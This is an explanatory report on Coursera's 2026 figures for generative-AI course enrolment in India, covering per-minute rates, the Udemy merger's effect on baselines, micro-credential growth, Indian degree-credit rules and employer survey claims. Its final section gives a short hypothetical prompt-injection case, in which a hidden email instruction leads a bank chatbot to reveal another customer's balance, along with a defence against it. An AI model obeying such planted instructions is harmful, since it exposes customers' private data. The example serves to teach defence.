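# Coursera's 2026 figures on generative AI course enrolment in India

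## The report, the companies behind it and the figures for India

People in India signed up for courses on generative AI at a rate of 12 a minute in 2026, up from six a minute in 2025, according to Coursera, an American company that sells online courses. Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images or computer code. The figures come from Coursera's *Global Skills Report 2026*, the eighth edition of a yearly study that compares countries by what their people sign up to learn. A rate of 12 a minute would add up to about 6.3 million sign-ups over a year. The worldwide rate was a little above 45 a minute, so India accounted for roughly a quarter of the total.

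Raj (2026), in *India's GenAI course enrollments double in 2026 to 12 per min*, also reported that sign-ups for AI micro-credentials rose 181 per cent in a year, and that India came 40th of 98 countries in a new ranking, the AI-Human Skills Synergy Index. A micro-credential is a short, assessed programme that ends in a certificate for one skill or job role. The index combines data on learners with a rating of how prepared each government is to use AI. India's rank is middling even though the country is Coursera's largest market for GenAI courses, as Sangani (2026) reported in February in *India emerges as global hub for GenAI education demand*.

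### Coursera and Udemy

The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Daphne Koller launched Coursera in 2012. It offers courses, certificates and full degrees from more than 375 universities and companies. *Google AI Essentials*, which The Siasat Daily's *India leads globally in GenAI learning with 3 enrollments per minute* lists among the courses Indian learners took in 2025, is a typical Coursera product in that a large company made it. Udemy, which Coursera absorbed in 2026, is a marketplace where instructors put up their own free or paid courses, according to the company profile in edgar.tools' *Udemy, Inc*. A Udemy course may have one person behind it, such as Yash Thakker, a technology firm founder whom Arab News' *Saudi Arabia climbs AI skills rankings* quotes as an instructor on the platform.

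Coursera and Udemy both earn money from individuals and organisations. Individuals take out a subscription (Coursera Plus or Udemy's Personal Plan) or buy single courses. Employers, universities and governments pay for access for their staff, students or citizens. Coursera (2026) reported revenue of $158.6 million from consumers and $140 million from enterprise customers for April to June, including Udemy's sales from 11 May. It had about 1.66 million paying subscribers and 12,107 enterprise customers. Coursera shares its revenue with the partners who supply the courses, and since January 2026 it has deducted a 15 per cent platform fee from eligible new sales before calculating their share, according to MarketBeat.

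FinancialContent's *COUR Q3 deep dive* (2026) reported that subscriptions made up nearly 90 per cent of the combined company's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Subscribers usually pay nothing extra to take another course, so enrolments can rise sharply without a similar rise in sales. In January to March 2026, before the merger, Coursera's revenue was 9 per cent higher than a year earlier, while AI enrolments across the two platforms rose 67 per cent in the year to March. AI is only part of the catalogue and the 9 per cent excludes Udemy's sales, but the gap is still wide enough to be a reason not to treat enrolments as purchases.

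Coursera and Udemy announced their merger on 17 December 2025. The Competition Commission of India cleared it on 25 March 2026, according to its *CCI approves the merger of Chess Merger Sub* (2026), and shareholders of both companies approved it on 9 April. Coursera announced its completion on 11 May. Udemy's shareholders received 0.8 of a Coursera share for each Udemy share, which gave them about 41 per cent of the combined company. Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026) describes an all-stock deal valued at $2.5 billion. That sum is the implied equity value of the two companies together, according to *Coursera to Combine with Udemy* (2025), a notice from Goodwin, a law firm that worked on the deal.

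The 2026 report is the first to draw on both companies' data, which changes the 2025 baseline as well as the result. Coursera alone had counted three GenAI enrolments a minute in India that year, not six. The data run to the end of March 2026, about six weeks before the merger closed, so Coursera combined the records of what were then two separate companies.

### A publisher that sells what it counts

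Coursera sells the courses whose enrolments it counts. It wrote the report for leaders in business, higher education and government, and it sells to these groups through Coursera for Business, Coursera for Campus and Coursera for Government. Savla (2026), in *Coursera's Udemy deal accelerates shift towards enterprise learning*, gives a consensus forecast that enterprise sales will rise from 34 per cent of Coursera's revenue in 2025 to 48 per cent in 2026. Consumer demand was soft in the autumn, when the publicity went out.

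According to Business Standard's *India ranks 40th in AI-human skills index, trails global soft skills growth*, Coursera's report included recommendations that Indian businesses, educational institutions and governments match learning programmes to particular jobs and assess AI and human skills together. To show the need, Coursera cited two consultancies. EY estimated that GenAI could transform 38 million Indian jobs by 2030, and Bain & Company projected that India will be short of one million AI workers by 2027.

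The counts are probably accurate, since Coursera can see how many people sign up on its own platform and, as a listed company, would be taking a foolish risk if it invented the number. Selection is a more realistic concern, because Coursera decides which courses belong in which category, which categories to publicise and which comparisons to draw, and outsiders do not have the enrolment records to repeat the analysis. The Indian coverage also gave growth rates without totals, so a reader cannot tell whether a category that grew by 181 per cent is large or small.

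Coursera released the findings country by country. Press coverage began on 29 September 2026, when Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks 6th globally for AI and human skills* (2026) led with the United Arab Emirates' place in the new index. FE News' *The UK's AI ambitions outpacing its workforce readiness* carried the British version, which opened with the UK's 19th place and a warning about its workforce. Saudi figures followed in October. On 19 October IT-Online's *AI course enrollments up 75%* (2026) covered South Africa, which ranked 73rd in the world but second among the 11 sub-Saharan countries in the index. The Indian figures came out on 26 November, nearly eight months after the end of the period they covered.

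### What the measures record

An enrolment is one person signing up for one course. Someone who joins three courses counts three times, and a sign-up counts even if the person never opens the first lesson.

In its first-quarter results, Coursera (2026) says it counts each account with a unique email address as one registered learner, after adjusting for spam, test accounts and cancellations, and does not intend the number as a measure of active engagement. Coursera's *2026's fastest growing skills and top learning trends from 2025* (2025) gives 191 million registered learners and 41.8 million enrolments. Coursera's daily average of 150,000 enrolments implies that the enrolment count covers only about nine months. Even if every enrolment came from a different person, fewer than a quarter of account holders could have joined a course in that time. The "300 million learners" behind the 2026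 report are also a count of registered learners, and Coursera used only a subset of their data.

A GenAI course is any course that Coursera classes as teaching generative AI, including both beginners' introductions and technical training. Each sign-up counts as one enrolment, whatever the course's length or difficulty.

Coursera uses the term "human skills" for abilities such as critical thinking, complex problem-solving, communication and innovation. Its list of themes also includes emotional intelligence, planning, and ethics and governance.

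Year-on-year growth compares April 2025 to March 2026 with the 12 months before. Growth of 125 per cent means 225 enrolments in the later year for every 100 in the earlier one, and growth of 181 per cent means 281. The per-minute rates are labelled only "2025" and "2026".

Suppose an accountant in Pune opens a Coursera account in June 2025 and enrols in three courses: an introduction to generative AI, a course on machine learning (the broader field of getting computers to learn from data) and a course on critical thinking. She finishes the introduction and abandons the other two after a week. Coursera now has one more registered learner and three more enrolments. The introduction adds one to the GenAI count and, like the machine-learning course, presumably also counts towards AI courses as a whole. The critical-thinking course adds one to human skills. The published India figures do not include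 a completion rate, the share of enrolments that end with the course finished, so they would not show that she finished only one of her three courses.

Suppose Meera also opens a Udemy account. Coursera (2026) told its users in May that the two platforms would stay separate for now and that nobody could merge accounts yet. A combined total would therefore count her twice, unless Coursera matched her email addresses. The enrolment figures would also be the same whether her new knowledge of GenAI won her a promotion or made no difference to her work.

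Khaleej Times reported Coursera's caution that the figures reflect learners on the platforms rather than whole populations, and that they do not show workplace outcomes. The British publicity text in FE News contradicts the first point by describing the index as measuring how far "national populations" are developing AI skills. The distinction matters for India because Coursera has about 34 million registered learners there, in a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

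### India beside the world

The table compares the Indian figures from Raj and Business Standard with the global ones, most of which come from Khaleej Times. All percentages are year-on-year growth in enrolments.

| Measure | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI enrolments per minute, 2025 | 6 | 25 |
| GenAI enrolments per minute, 2026 | 12 | more than 45 |
| GenAI courses | 125% | 132% |
| All AI courses | 57% | 67% |
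| AI micro-credentials | 181% | 122% |
| Critical thinking | 65% | 107% |
| Complex problem-solving | 55% | 126% |
| Innovation | 62% | 74% |
| AI-Human Skills Synergy Index | 40th of 98 (12th in Asia-Pacific) | – |

Indian growth beat the global figure only in AI micro-credentials. It was lower in the other five categories, by 7 percentage points for GenAI courses and by 71 for complex problem-solving, the widest of the human-skills gaps calculated in Business Today's *38 million Indian jobs could be transformed by AI by 2030*. Indian enrolments still rose by more than half in every category in the table. Growth rates also don't show how many people were already taking these courses, so India could trail on growth in critical thinking and still have more people studying it than most countries do.

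The GenAI rows are harder to reconcile. India grew slightly more slowly than the world according to the percentages, but faster according to the per-minute rates. India's rate rose from six to 12, or 100 per cent, while the world's rose from 25 to just over 45, or about 80 per cent. The rows therefore cannot all describe the same count over the same months.

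## Whether GenAI enrolments doubled

Indian GenAI enrolments roughly doubled. By Coursera's figures, they rose from six to 12 a minute, which is an increase of between 77 and 127 per cent after allowing for rounding. Both rates include Udemy, and most of the increase was probably there rather than on Coursera. Several older figures for India that are still in circulation are inconsistent with the new rates and with each other.

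A year has 525,600 minutes, so six enrolments a minute would come to about 3.2 million a year, and 12 a minute to about 6.3 million. Nobody has counted 6.3 million Indian enrolments; the total is extrapolated from the rate. Raj reported the rate of 12 a minute for 2026 on 27 November, with five weeks of the year left, and Coursera's data stop at the end of March.

Worldwide, 25 enrolments a minute would come to about 13 million a year, and 45 a minute to nearly 24 million. India's share was 24 per cent in 2025 (six of 25) and just under 27 per cent in 2026 (12 of 45), but rounding could account for the increase. Six could stand for anything from 5.5 to 6.5, which would put the 2025 share between 22 and 26 per cent. Coursera also gives the latest global rate only as "45+", and if the true rate were 49, India's share would again be about 24 per cent. The rates are only precise enough to put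 India's share at about a quarter in both years.

### The change of baseline

In December 2025, The Siasat Daily reported Coursera's earlier rate for India that year, three GenAI enrolments a minute. The 2026 report gives six because it adds Udemy's enrolments, which it does for both years.

The like-for-like comparison is therefore between 12 and six, which is a doubling. Comparing 12 with three would wrongly suggest a quadrupling. The three and the six are easy to confuse because both carry the label "2025" and the December articles are still online.

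Udemy's share can be roughly estimated by subtracting Coursera's own rate from the combined one. In India in 2025, the combined rate was six enrolments a minute and Coursera's was three, which leaves three for Udemy. By mid-2026 the combined rate was 12 and Coursera's had reportedly reached five, which leaves seven. Worldwide, Coursera put its own rate at 14 a minute in 2025, and Axios reported in May 2026 that someone had joined a GenAI course every three seconds so far that year, or 20 a minute.

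| GenAI enrolments per minute | India, 2025 | India, 2026 | World, 2025 | World, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursera and Udemy together | 6 | 12 | 25 | 45+ |
| Coursera alone | 3 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Udemy, by subtraction | 3 | 7 | 11 | 25+ |

Each figure is rounded to a whole number and can be off by up to a half, so the estimates for Udemy in India can be off by up to one. That gives a range of two to four a minute in 2025 and six to eight in 2026. Coursera's figure of five is from mid-2026, but the combined figure of 12 is probably from earlier in the year. If so, Coursera's share of the 12 was a little under five and Udemy's a little over seven.

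On the central estimates, Coursera's Indian enrolments rose by about two-thirds while Udemy's more than doubled, and Udemy supplied four of the six extra enrolments a minute. Udemy also supplied most of the global increase, about 14 of the 20 extra enrolments a minute, and this calculation doesn't depend on the Indian figure of five. "Every three seconds" could mean anything from 17 to 24 a minute, but even at 24 Udemy would account for half of the global increase.

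More than half of the sign-ups behind the "12 a minute" headline were for courses on Udemy's open marketplace, so a reader who pictures Indians joining courses from Google or a university is probably wrong about those sign-ups.

Udemy's earlier publications can't be used to check its part of the total. For its *2026 Global Learning & Skills Trends Report* (2026), Udemy measured how much course content its business customers' staff consumed between July 2024 and June 2025, not how many people signed up across the whole site. On that measure, generative AI grew by 42 per cent and prompt engineering (writing instructions for an AI model) by 782 per cent. Udemy listed ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and prompt engineering separately from generative AI, so Coursera had to decide which of these topics to include in a combined GenAI count. A broad definition would give Udemy a much larger number than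 a narrow one. The definition matters less for the growth rate, provided Coursera applied it to both years.

### Why the rates and the percentages disagree

Business Standard reported that Indian GenAI enrolments grew by 125 per cent, alongside the doubling from six a minute to 12. A 125 per cent rise from six would bring the rate to 13.5 a minute. Both claims could be true of the same months, but this is somewhat unlikely, because the 2025 rate would have to be between 5.50 and 5.56 a minute, rounded up to six, and the 2026 rate just under 12.5, rounded down to 12.

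Rounding cannot explain the mismatch in the global figures. At the reported growth of 132 per cent, 25 enrolments a minute would have become 58, which Coursera is unlikely to have described as "45+".

The previous year's report had the same problem, before Udemy was involved. Coursera (2025) reported that global GenAI enrolments had risen from eight a minute in 2024 to 12 in 2025, an increase of 50 per cent, but in the same paragraph it reported that GenAI enrolments had grown by 195 per cent.

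A similar mismatch appeared in January 2026, when FE News carried a Coursera announcement that gave growth of 234 per cent alongside a rate of 14 enrolments a minute. The rate for the whole platform had risen by only 75 per cent, from eight a minute in 2024. In that case the cause is visible. The 234 per cent covered enterprise learners, the nearly six million people whose employer, university or government pays for their access. In its *Job Skills Report 2026* (2026), Coursera treated them as a guide to trends among all its 191 million registered learners. The 14 a minute seems to cover everyone, since Coursera (2026) did not tie it to enterprise customers and had used the same number in its review of 2025.

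For the *Global Skills Report 2026*, the most likely cause is that the rates and the percentages cover different months. The percentages compare two years that each end in March, but Coursera's page for the report labels the earlier global rate "2025" and gives no months for either rate. Vanguardia's *Se rezaga México en preparación para IA* links the rate of more than 45 to the 2026 edition of the report rather than to the year 2026, and FE News dates a year-on-year increase only as "between 2025 and 2026".

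Coursera also tends to label rates with a year that isn't over. It published its 2025 rate of 12 a minute in the middle of that year, and its review of 2025 seems to have covered only about nine months. So a "2026" rate taken from data that end in March may well describe only January to March.

Suppose it does, and suppose the "2025" rate covers January to September, like the review. The midpoints of the two periods are then nine months apart, so the rates reflect only three-quarters of a year's growth. At a steady 132 per cent a year, the global rate would rise from 25 a minute to 25 × 2.32^0.75, or about 47, which fits "more than 45". At 125 per cent a year, India's rate would rise from six to 6 × 2.25^0.75, or about 11, and would round to 12 if the six was really 6.3 or more. Coursera has not confirmed any of this, and growth is never perfectly steady, but these dates would make each pair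 of rates consistent with its growth percentage. "Doubled" would then slightly understate a full year's growth.

A difference in categories could produce the same mismatch. Coursera gives the 125 per cent figure in a list of skills, alongside AI security and agentic workflows (the use of AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves). The per-minute rates count sign-ups for GenAI courses. If a course can teach several skills, the two counts may cover different courses. This seems less likely to be the main cause, because the gap between rates and percentages is large for the world and small for India, and Coursera presumably sorts courses the same way everywhere.

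Whichever explanation is right, the percentages are better for comparing countries because they cover the same two years in each. India's 125 per cent rise in GenAI enrolments was fairly ordinary, and a little below the global figure. Enrolments rose by 203 per cent in the Philippines, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippines ranks 63rd globally in new workforce skills index* (2026), by 161 per cent in South Africa, according to ITWeb's *Spike in AI course enrolments in SA*, and by 72 per cent in Colombia, according to ENTER.CO's *¿Qué habilidades de IA están aprendiendo los colombianos*.

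Large percentage increases are easier to reach from a small base, which statisticians call a base effect. A country with 0.6 enrolments a minute in 2025, a tenth of India's rate, could match the Philippines' 203 per cent growth by adding 1.2 a minute, whereas India added about six. India's growth rate is unremarkable, but the per-minute figures draw attention to its very large volume.

The doubling also applies only to GenAI courses. Enrolments in all AI courses in India, a category that presumably includes GenAI, grew by 57 per cent, so a headline saying that Indians were joining "AI courses" at twice the previous rate would be wrong. If both percentages are correct and enrolments in other AI courses did not fall, GenAI courses made up at most 46 per cent of Indian AI enrolments in the earlier year.

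### Coursera's earlier counts for India

Published figures for the Indian rate before 2025 conflict. Coursera (2025) counted more than 1.3 million Indian GenAI enrolments in 2024, or about 2.5 a minute. Sangani, after interviewing Coursera's chief technology officer, Mustafa Furniturewala, gave a rate of one every four minutes for 2023 and one every three minutes for 2024, which would make about 176,000 enrolments in 2024. Other press accounts put the 2024 rate at one a minute, which would make about 527,000.

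A running total from 2025 helps to choose between the three possible figures for 2024. Business Today's *India leads in GenAI enrollment but faces skill gaps* (2025) reports that India had reached 2.6 million GenAI enrolments by the middle of that year. Sangani's rate for 2023 gives 0.13 million enrolments, and three a minute for the first half of 2025 gives 0.78 million. Adding 1.3 million for 2024 brings the total to 2.2 million. If the 2024 rate was one a minute, the total is 1.4 million, and if it was one every three minutes, the total is only 1.1 million.

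So 1.3 million is by far the best fit, though it leaves 0.4 million enrolments unexplained. The global figures have a similar gap. Coursera's *Global Skills Report 2025* (2025) gives a running total of over 8 million enrolments, but its rates of about one enrolment a minute in 2023 and eight in 2024, plus five months at 12, add up to 7.3 million. Rounding might explain most of the global gap. Coursera may also have reclassified some older courses as GenAI, which would raise the running total without changing the rates it had already published.

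Business Today also reported that India's count was up 107 per cent. A 107 per cent rise to 2.6 million implies an earlier count of about 1.26 million, which is close to the 1.3 million for 2024. Coursera may therefore have compared two running totals, in which case the 1.3 million would include 2023 as well. Taking out 2023 lowers the rate only slightly, from about 2.5 enrolments a minute to 2.2.

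Either way, Sangani's rates for 2023 and 2024 make the growth look much larger than it was. They imply a ninefold rise in a single year, from one enrolment every three minutes to three every minute, when a rise from about 2.5 a minute to three is only a fifth. The global rate on Coursera rose from eight a minute to 14 over the same period, so a ninefold jump in India would have been extraordinary. One enrolment every three minutes would also have given India only about 4 per cent of the world's GenAI enrolments in 2024.

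The figure of 3.6 million has also caused confusion about the period it covers. The Siasat Daily reported it in December 2025 next to the rate of three enrolments a minute, without making the period clear. Free Press Journal's *India Leads Globally With 3.6 Million GenAI Enrollments In 2025* (2025) gave it in the headline as the total for the year. But three a minute comes to only 1.6 million over a full year, and 3.6 million would need nearly seven a minute.

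The 3.6 million figure makes sense as a running total. It is one million more than the mid-2025 figure of 2.6 million, and at three enrolments a minute, a million take about 231 days, or seven and a half months. Counting back from mid-December gives late April, a plausible date for the data in a report published in June. Sangani's figure of roughly 4 million in February 2026 fits the same trend. Sangani described it as 4 million of Coursera's 34 million Indian learners, but it is almost certainly a count of enrolments. The number of learners must be smaller, since some will have enrolled in more than one course.

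Taking 3.6 million as the total for 2025 would also make any comparison with the new report misleading. The combined rate of six enrolments a minute comes to about 3.2 million a year, so enrolments would appear to have fallen even though Udemy was added. Comparing 6.3 million with 3.6 million would suggest growth of 75 per cent, but the first figure is a projected yearly total for two platforms and the second is a running total for one.

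### More courses to join

Coursera had about 700 GenAI courses in mid-2025 and more than 1,100 by January 2026. A larger catalogue can raise the enrolment count in several ways, and some are better evidence of demand than others. A course on GenAI for lawyers may attract a lawyer who would never have joined a general introduction. Someone who has finished the introduction may take a second course, which adds to the enrolment count and to what that person has studied, but not to the number of learners. A provider might also split one long course into three short ones, and then the same person learning the same material would count three times.

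Average enrolments per course were about one an hour both in mid-2025, when 700 courses drew 12 enrolments a minute, and in early 2026, if the rate of 20 a minute is divided among January's 1,100 courses. Using January's figure of 14 a minute instead gives about three-quarters of an enrolment per course per hour, but this probably understates the new courses' popularity, because that figure seems to describe most of 2025, when the catalogue was still growing.

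On Coursera, GenAI enrolments grew by about two-thirds between mid-2025 and early 2026, and the number of GenAI courses grew by somewhat more than half. Rising demand could explain both increases, since universities and companies make GenAI courses because people want them, so the figures don't show that the new courses caused the new enrolments. GenAI courses account for a larger share of enrolments than of courses. They made up about 9 per cent of the roughly 12,000 courses on Coursera, while 14 enrolments a minute is about 13 per cent of the 150,000 enrolments Coursera recorded on a typical day in 2025.

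Counting the people who joined at least one GenAI course in each year would show how much of the growth came from new learners and how much from existing learners taking more courses. Coursera could get this count from its account records. The count would be most useful for Udemy, which probably accounted for most of the increase in India and lets instructors add their own courses.

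## AI micro-credentials and the 181 per cent rise

Indian enrolments in AI micro-credentials rose by 181 per cent in the year to March 2026, while enrolments in all AI courses rose by 57 per cent. Indians who study AI online therefore seem to be moving towards programmes that end in an assessed certificate, though the size of the shift is unclear without the number of enrolments at the start of the year.

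### What counts as a micro-credential

Aryaman Gupta, in *Skill-based courses create job-ready grads, says Coursera report*, defines micro-credentials as "short, certified courses of assessed learning" that supplement a degree. In its *Guide to Design, Issue and Recognise Micro-Credentials* (2023), the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, advises issuers to state what the holder has learned, roughly how many hours of study it took and how much academic credit the credential carries.

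A micro-credential includes an assessment, unlike a certificate of attendance, which shows only that someone turned up or played all the videos. A single course is a unit of teaching and may end in a test, a certificate, both or neither. A Professional Certificate is a series of Coursera courses in which a company such as Google or IBM trains people for a particular job. A degree takes years, covers a whole field and comes from an institution with the legal power to award it.

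The Australian Department of Education has complained that universities, vocational colleges and industry have no consistent definition of micro-credentials. Coursera (2026) treats Professional Certificates and Specializations (series of courses on one subject) as micro-credentials, so its count presumably depends on which products it offers.

Google AI Essentials, one of the programmes popular in India in 2025, is a borderline micro-credential. Google launched it on Coursera in 2024 as a single beginners' course of under ten hours, priced at $49 in the United States and in rupees in India. Learners watch short videos, practise writing prompts and take graded quizzes, and those who pass get a Google-branded certificate. Coursera's standard wording for a course certificate is that the holder has completed an online non-credit course authorised by the partner and offered by Coursera.

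Coursera has since divided Google AI Essentials into five short courses and now lists them together as a Specialization. A sign-up that once counted only as a course enrolment may now also count as a micro-credential enrolment, for much the same material. If the change came during the year to March 2026, some of India's 181 per cent rise could be due to relabelling.

The 181 per cent rise probably applies to Coursera alone, even though the report combines data from Coursera and Udemy. Udemy's usual certificate requires finishing all the lectures but not passing a test, so it is closer to a certificate of attendance than to a micro-credential.

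### India compared with other countries

Coursera has published the same measure of growth for several other countries. The figures for South Africa come from IT-Online, for Saudi Arabia from Arab News, and for Ghana and Nigeria from Whitehead (2026), *AI Micro-Credential Enrolments Nearly Double in Ghana and Nigeria, Coursera Report Finds*. The last column of the table shows the change in micro-credential enrolments relative to enrolments in all AI courses. For India, 281 divided by 157 is 1.79, a relative rise of 79 per cent.

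| | AI micro-credentials | All AI courses | Micro-credentials relative to courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | +181% | +57% | +79% |
| World | +122% | +67% | +33% |
| Ghana | +95% | – | – |
| Nigeria | +93% | – | – |
| South Africa | +74% | +75% | −1% |
| Saudi Arabia | +62% | +39% | +17% |

The last column is the best evidence that India was distinctive, because Indian learners moved towards micro-credentials much more strongly than learners worldwide did. In South Africa, AI micro-credentials grew no faster than AI courses in general, so their 74 per cent rise could just reflect a wider interest in AI. The calculation doesn't need a starting number, but it can't show whether micro-credential enrolments were a fifth or a hundredth of AI course enrolments.

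India's lead over other countries is probably larger than the difference between 181 and 122 per cent, because the global figure includes India. If India had a quarter of the world's AI micro-credential enrolments in the earlier year, as it did for GenAI courses, then enrolments in the rest of the world grew by about 102 per cent.

AI micro-credentials also grew much faster than micro-credentials in general, which rose by 31 per cent in South Africa and 28 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Coursera reports that worldwide enrolments in all micro-credentials rose by nearly 50 per cent over roughly the same period.

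### The missing starting number

Coursera could truthfully publish "up 181 per cent" for increases of very different sizes, depending on the starting number of enrolments. If Indians made 20,000 AI micro-credential enrolments in the year to March 2025, a 181 per cent rise would add 36,200, bringing the total to 56,200. If they made 400,000, it would add 724,000, which is 20 times as many, bringing the total to 1,124,000.

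The base effect is a particular worry here because AI micro-credentials are a new category that Coursera has been expanding quickly, and a few popular new certificates can multiply a small total.

The nearest published number is for Professional Certificates in all subjects. Business Today reported in 2025 that Indian enrolments in these certificates had grown by 23 per cent in a year to 3.3 million. That looks like a running total, in which case about 620,000 of the enrolments were new that year.

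Coursera's global figures support this reading. Entry-level Professional Certificates had 15.4 million enrolments by June 2025, according to Coursera, and over 20 million a year later, according to *Introducing Coursera's Micro-Credentials Report 2026* (Baker Stein, 2026). The running total therefore rose by at least 30 per cent, close to the 32 per cent that Baker Stein gives as growth in the "rate of enrollment".

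Only some of those roughly 620,000 Indian enrolments were for AI certificates, and the figure excludes Specializations. The base for the 181 per cent rise could plausibly be in the tens of thousands or the low hundreds of thousands.

Even an exact count of enrolments would not measure how many Indians hold an AI micro-credential. If one enrolment in ten led to a certificate, the 56,200 enrolments in the smaller case would produce 5,620 certificates. Many would also come later, since someone who began a six-month programme in February 2026 could hardly have finished it by the end of March. The count also would not measure how many people want a micro-credential, because some may want one but be unable to pay.

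### Credit towards an Indian degree

Indian students can already count some online study towards a degree, but the clearest rule covers only the government's own courses. Universities largely decide for themselves whether to count a Coursera certificate.

The common system is the National Credit Framework, which measures school, university and vocational study in the same unit, the credit. The committee that drew it up included the University Grants Commission (UGC), which regulates universities, and NCVET, which regulates vocational training, according to the official *SOP for Operationalization of National Credit Framework (NCrF) in Higher Education*. NCVET's *Policies and Guidelines* describes the system as "one single credit framework" for carrying out the National Education Policy of 2020.

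Parthiban (2024) reports in *UGC clears path for skill courses, micro-credentials in all HEIs* that one university credit represents 15 hours of theory, 30 hours of practical work or 40 to 45 hours of learning on the job. Courses that follow the national framework for vocational qualifications earn one credit for every 30 hours, whatever the type of learning. A ten-hour programme such as Google AI Essentials would therefore earn a third of a credit, or two-thirds if a university treated it all as theory. A three-year Indian degree normally requires at least 120 credits.

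The UGC's 2023 plan for short skill courses involved much longer programmes. *UGC approves guidelines on short-term skill courses* (Radhika, 2023) reported that the courses would last three to six months and be worth 12 to 30 credits. Even 12 credits of pure theory would take 180 hours.

Under the established rule on online credit, a university may let students take up to 40 per cent of a semester's courses on SWAYAM, the government's free learning portal, according to Telegraph India's *UGC Directs HEIs to Integrate SWAYAM MOOCs, Complete Registration on Time*. A student with five courses in a semester could take two of them there.

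For the semester that began in July 2026, the UGC gave universities until 10 March to report how many SWAYAM courses matched their curricula, how many credits they needed and which courses were missing, according to Telegraph India's *UGC Directs HEIs to Map SWAYAM Courses for July 2026 Sem*. An advisory committee at each university then chose suitable courses and decided how credits would transfer, and the university published the approved list. Students had until 31 August to register for most courses, though registration for some courses run by the engineering institutes closed in July.

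The UGC's rules for micro-credentials are less settled. In November 2024 it approved guidelines that would let skill courses and micro-credentials supply up to half the credits for a degree at an ordinary university. The limit would be 60 per cent at universities that specialise in vocational skills, or 70 per cent with special permission. Any student already enrolled in a degree programme could take them, in or outside their own subject, according to Careers360's *UGC drafts guidelines for introducing skill-based courses, micro-credentials in HEIs*.

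The University Grants Commission (2024) issued the guidelines on 31 December as a draft, with 30 days for comments, and no final version seems to have followed. According to the draft, the National Credit Framework already allows up to half of a student's credits to come from other areas, including micro-credentials. That limit may therefore not depend on the draft, but the detailed procedure for universities does.

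Some universities give credit for Coursera programmes. EdTechReview reported that Vishwakarma University in Pune awards four credits for each Professional Certificate it recommends. That is a thirtieth of a 120-credit degree. The university, not Coursera, awards the credits and enters them in the Academic Bank of Credits, a national online store from which students can transfer them. The regulator's *Public notice and Advisory* (University Grants Commission, 2026) gave institutions until 30 June to upload credit data for the 2025 examinations and called the deadline final.

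Coursera has tried to make the decision easier for universities. Ten certificates from Google and IBM joined the vocational qualifications framework in 2024, according to India Education Diary's *95% of Indian higher education leaders agree micro-credentials create job-ready graduates*. Coursera's survey that year included more than 180 Indian higher education leaders, and found that 52 per cent of the Indian institutions that offered micro-credentials gave credit for them. The obstacles leaders named were doubts about quality (26 per cent), resistance from teaching staff (24 per cent) and difficulty fitting the programmes into existing courses (15 per cent).

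Credit seems to matter a good deal to students. The Indian Express' *89% of Indian employers rely heavily on skills-based hiring* reports that in Coursera's 2026 survey, 73 per cent of Indian students said they were likely to pursue a micro-credential with a formal credit recommendation, while only 21 per cent said they were likely to pursue one without it. If students act on that preference, firmer credit rules could raise enrolments considerably even if what employers want stays the same.

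### What employers told Coursera

Employers may have good reason to value these certificates. A company with thousands of applicants for a junior job can't easily tell who uses an AI tool well, and a degree syllabus may be older than the tool. An assessed certificate from Google or Microsoft is inexpensive evidence of that skill, and hiring someone who has one may save the employer some training.

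Coursera's main support for this argument is its *Micro-Credentials Impact Report 2026*, published in June. Coursera and the research firm Rep Data carried out the underlying survey online and by telephone in February and March 2026. It covered India, the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines. Barchart's *92% of US employers willing to offer higher starting salaries to graduates* gives the sample in each country as about 300 students and recent graduates, 100 employers and 100 higher education leaders, which makes about 3,500 people across all seven.

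Across the seven countries, 94 per cent of employers said they were willing to offer higher starting salaries to graduates with micro-credentials. The figure was 92 per cent in the United States and 89 per cent in Britain, according to FE News' *89% of UK employers willing to offer higher starting salaries to graduates*. In India it was 100 per cent. Free Press Journal's *58% of Indian employers ready to pay over 15% more* reports that 58 per cent of Indian employers would pay over 15 per cent more for a GenAI micro-credential, the highest share of the seven countries. Among Indian employers, 81 per cent said candidates with micro-credentials moved through hiring faster, and 97 per cent said these recruits performed better in their first year.

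These answers are weak evidence about hiring or pay. Employers can say they would pay more without having to do it, and the survey did not check their answers against job offers or payrolls. Because all 100 employers agreed, the answers also don't show which of them would really pay more and which were being agreeable. Even a sincere employer might pay every new graduate on the same fixed scale.

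The sample makes the problem worse because it is hardly typical of Indian employers, many of which are very small. Baker Stein reports that 96 per cent of the employers surveyed had hired at least three graduates with micro-credentials in the previous year. And with only 100 respondents, the 58 per cent could be anywhere from about 48 to 68 per cent even if Coursera had picked the employers at random.

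In India, 91 per cent of graduates with micro-credentials said they had found a job in their field within 12 months, but the published results give no figure for similar graduates without them. People who take extra courses may be more ambitious or better connected, and might have found work anyway.

The rise from 90 per cent of employers in the 2025 edition to 94 per cent in 2026 does not show that demand is growing, because the two samples are not comparable. The earlier survey drew on just over 2,000 students and employers in six regions (Coursera, 2025).

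Coursera has a commercial interest in these figures, and its claims have become stronger as they have been repeated. In October, Ashutosh Gupta, its managing director for India and Asia-Pacific, said there was "a nearly 15 per cent jump in the salary offered" to professionals who complete one of Coursera's micro-credentials. Business Standard's *AI course sign-ups remain high, micro-credentials gain traction* (2026) reported the remark alongside the 94 per cent figure, which it attributed to employers of people who had taken micro-credentials on Coursera. The survey had asked employers about graduates with micro-credentials in general, and about what they were willing to pay. If the 15 per cent figure comes from that survey, it reflects what employers said they would pay rather than the salaries they offered. Studies that track certificate holders, such as the Stanford employment research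 listed on Coursera's *Reports* page, are a better test of whether employers do what they say.

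## Specialised AI courses and the slower growth in human skills

Indian AI enrolments grew fastest in specialised subjects. In the year to March 2026, sign-ups rose by 296 per cent for AI security and by 238 per cent for agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a multi-step task. Enrolments in courses on critical thinking, complex problem-solving and innovation grew more slowly in India than worldwide. Coursera and the Indian press took this as a sign that the country needs to strengthen the human skills people use alongside AI, which may well be true, but the enrolment figures are poor evidence for it.

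### What the fastest-growing subjects teach

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data people put into them, from attack and misuse. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email that tells the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, a trick known as prompt injection. A student of AI security might try this on a test copy of the chatbot, then give the chatbot access only to the records of the customer it is answering, so that it cannot reveal anyone else's. Business Today's *Investing in your career* recommends the subject to cybersecurity professionals, technology consultants and risk managers.

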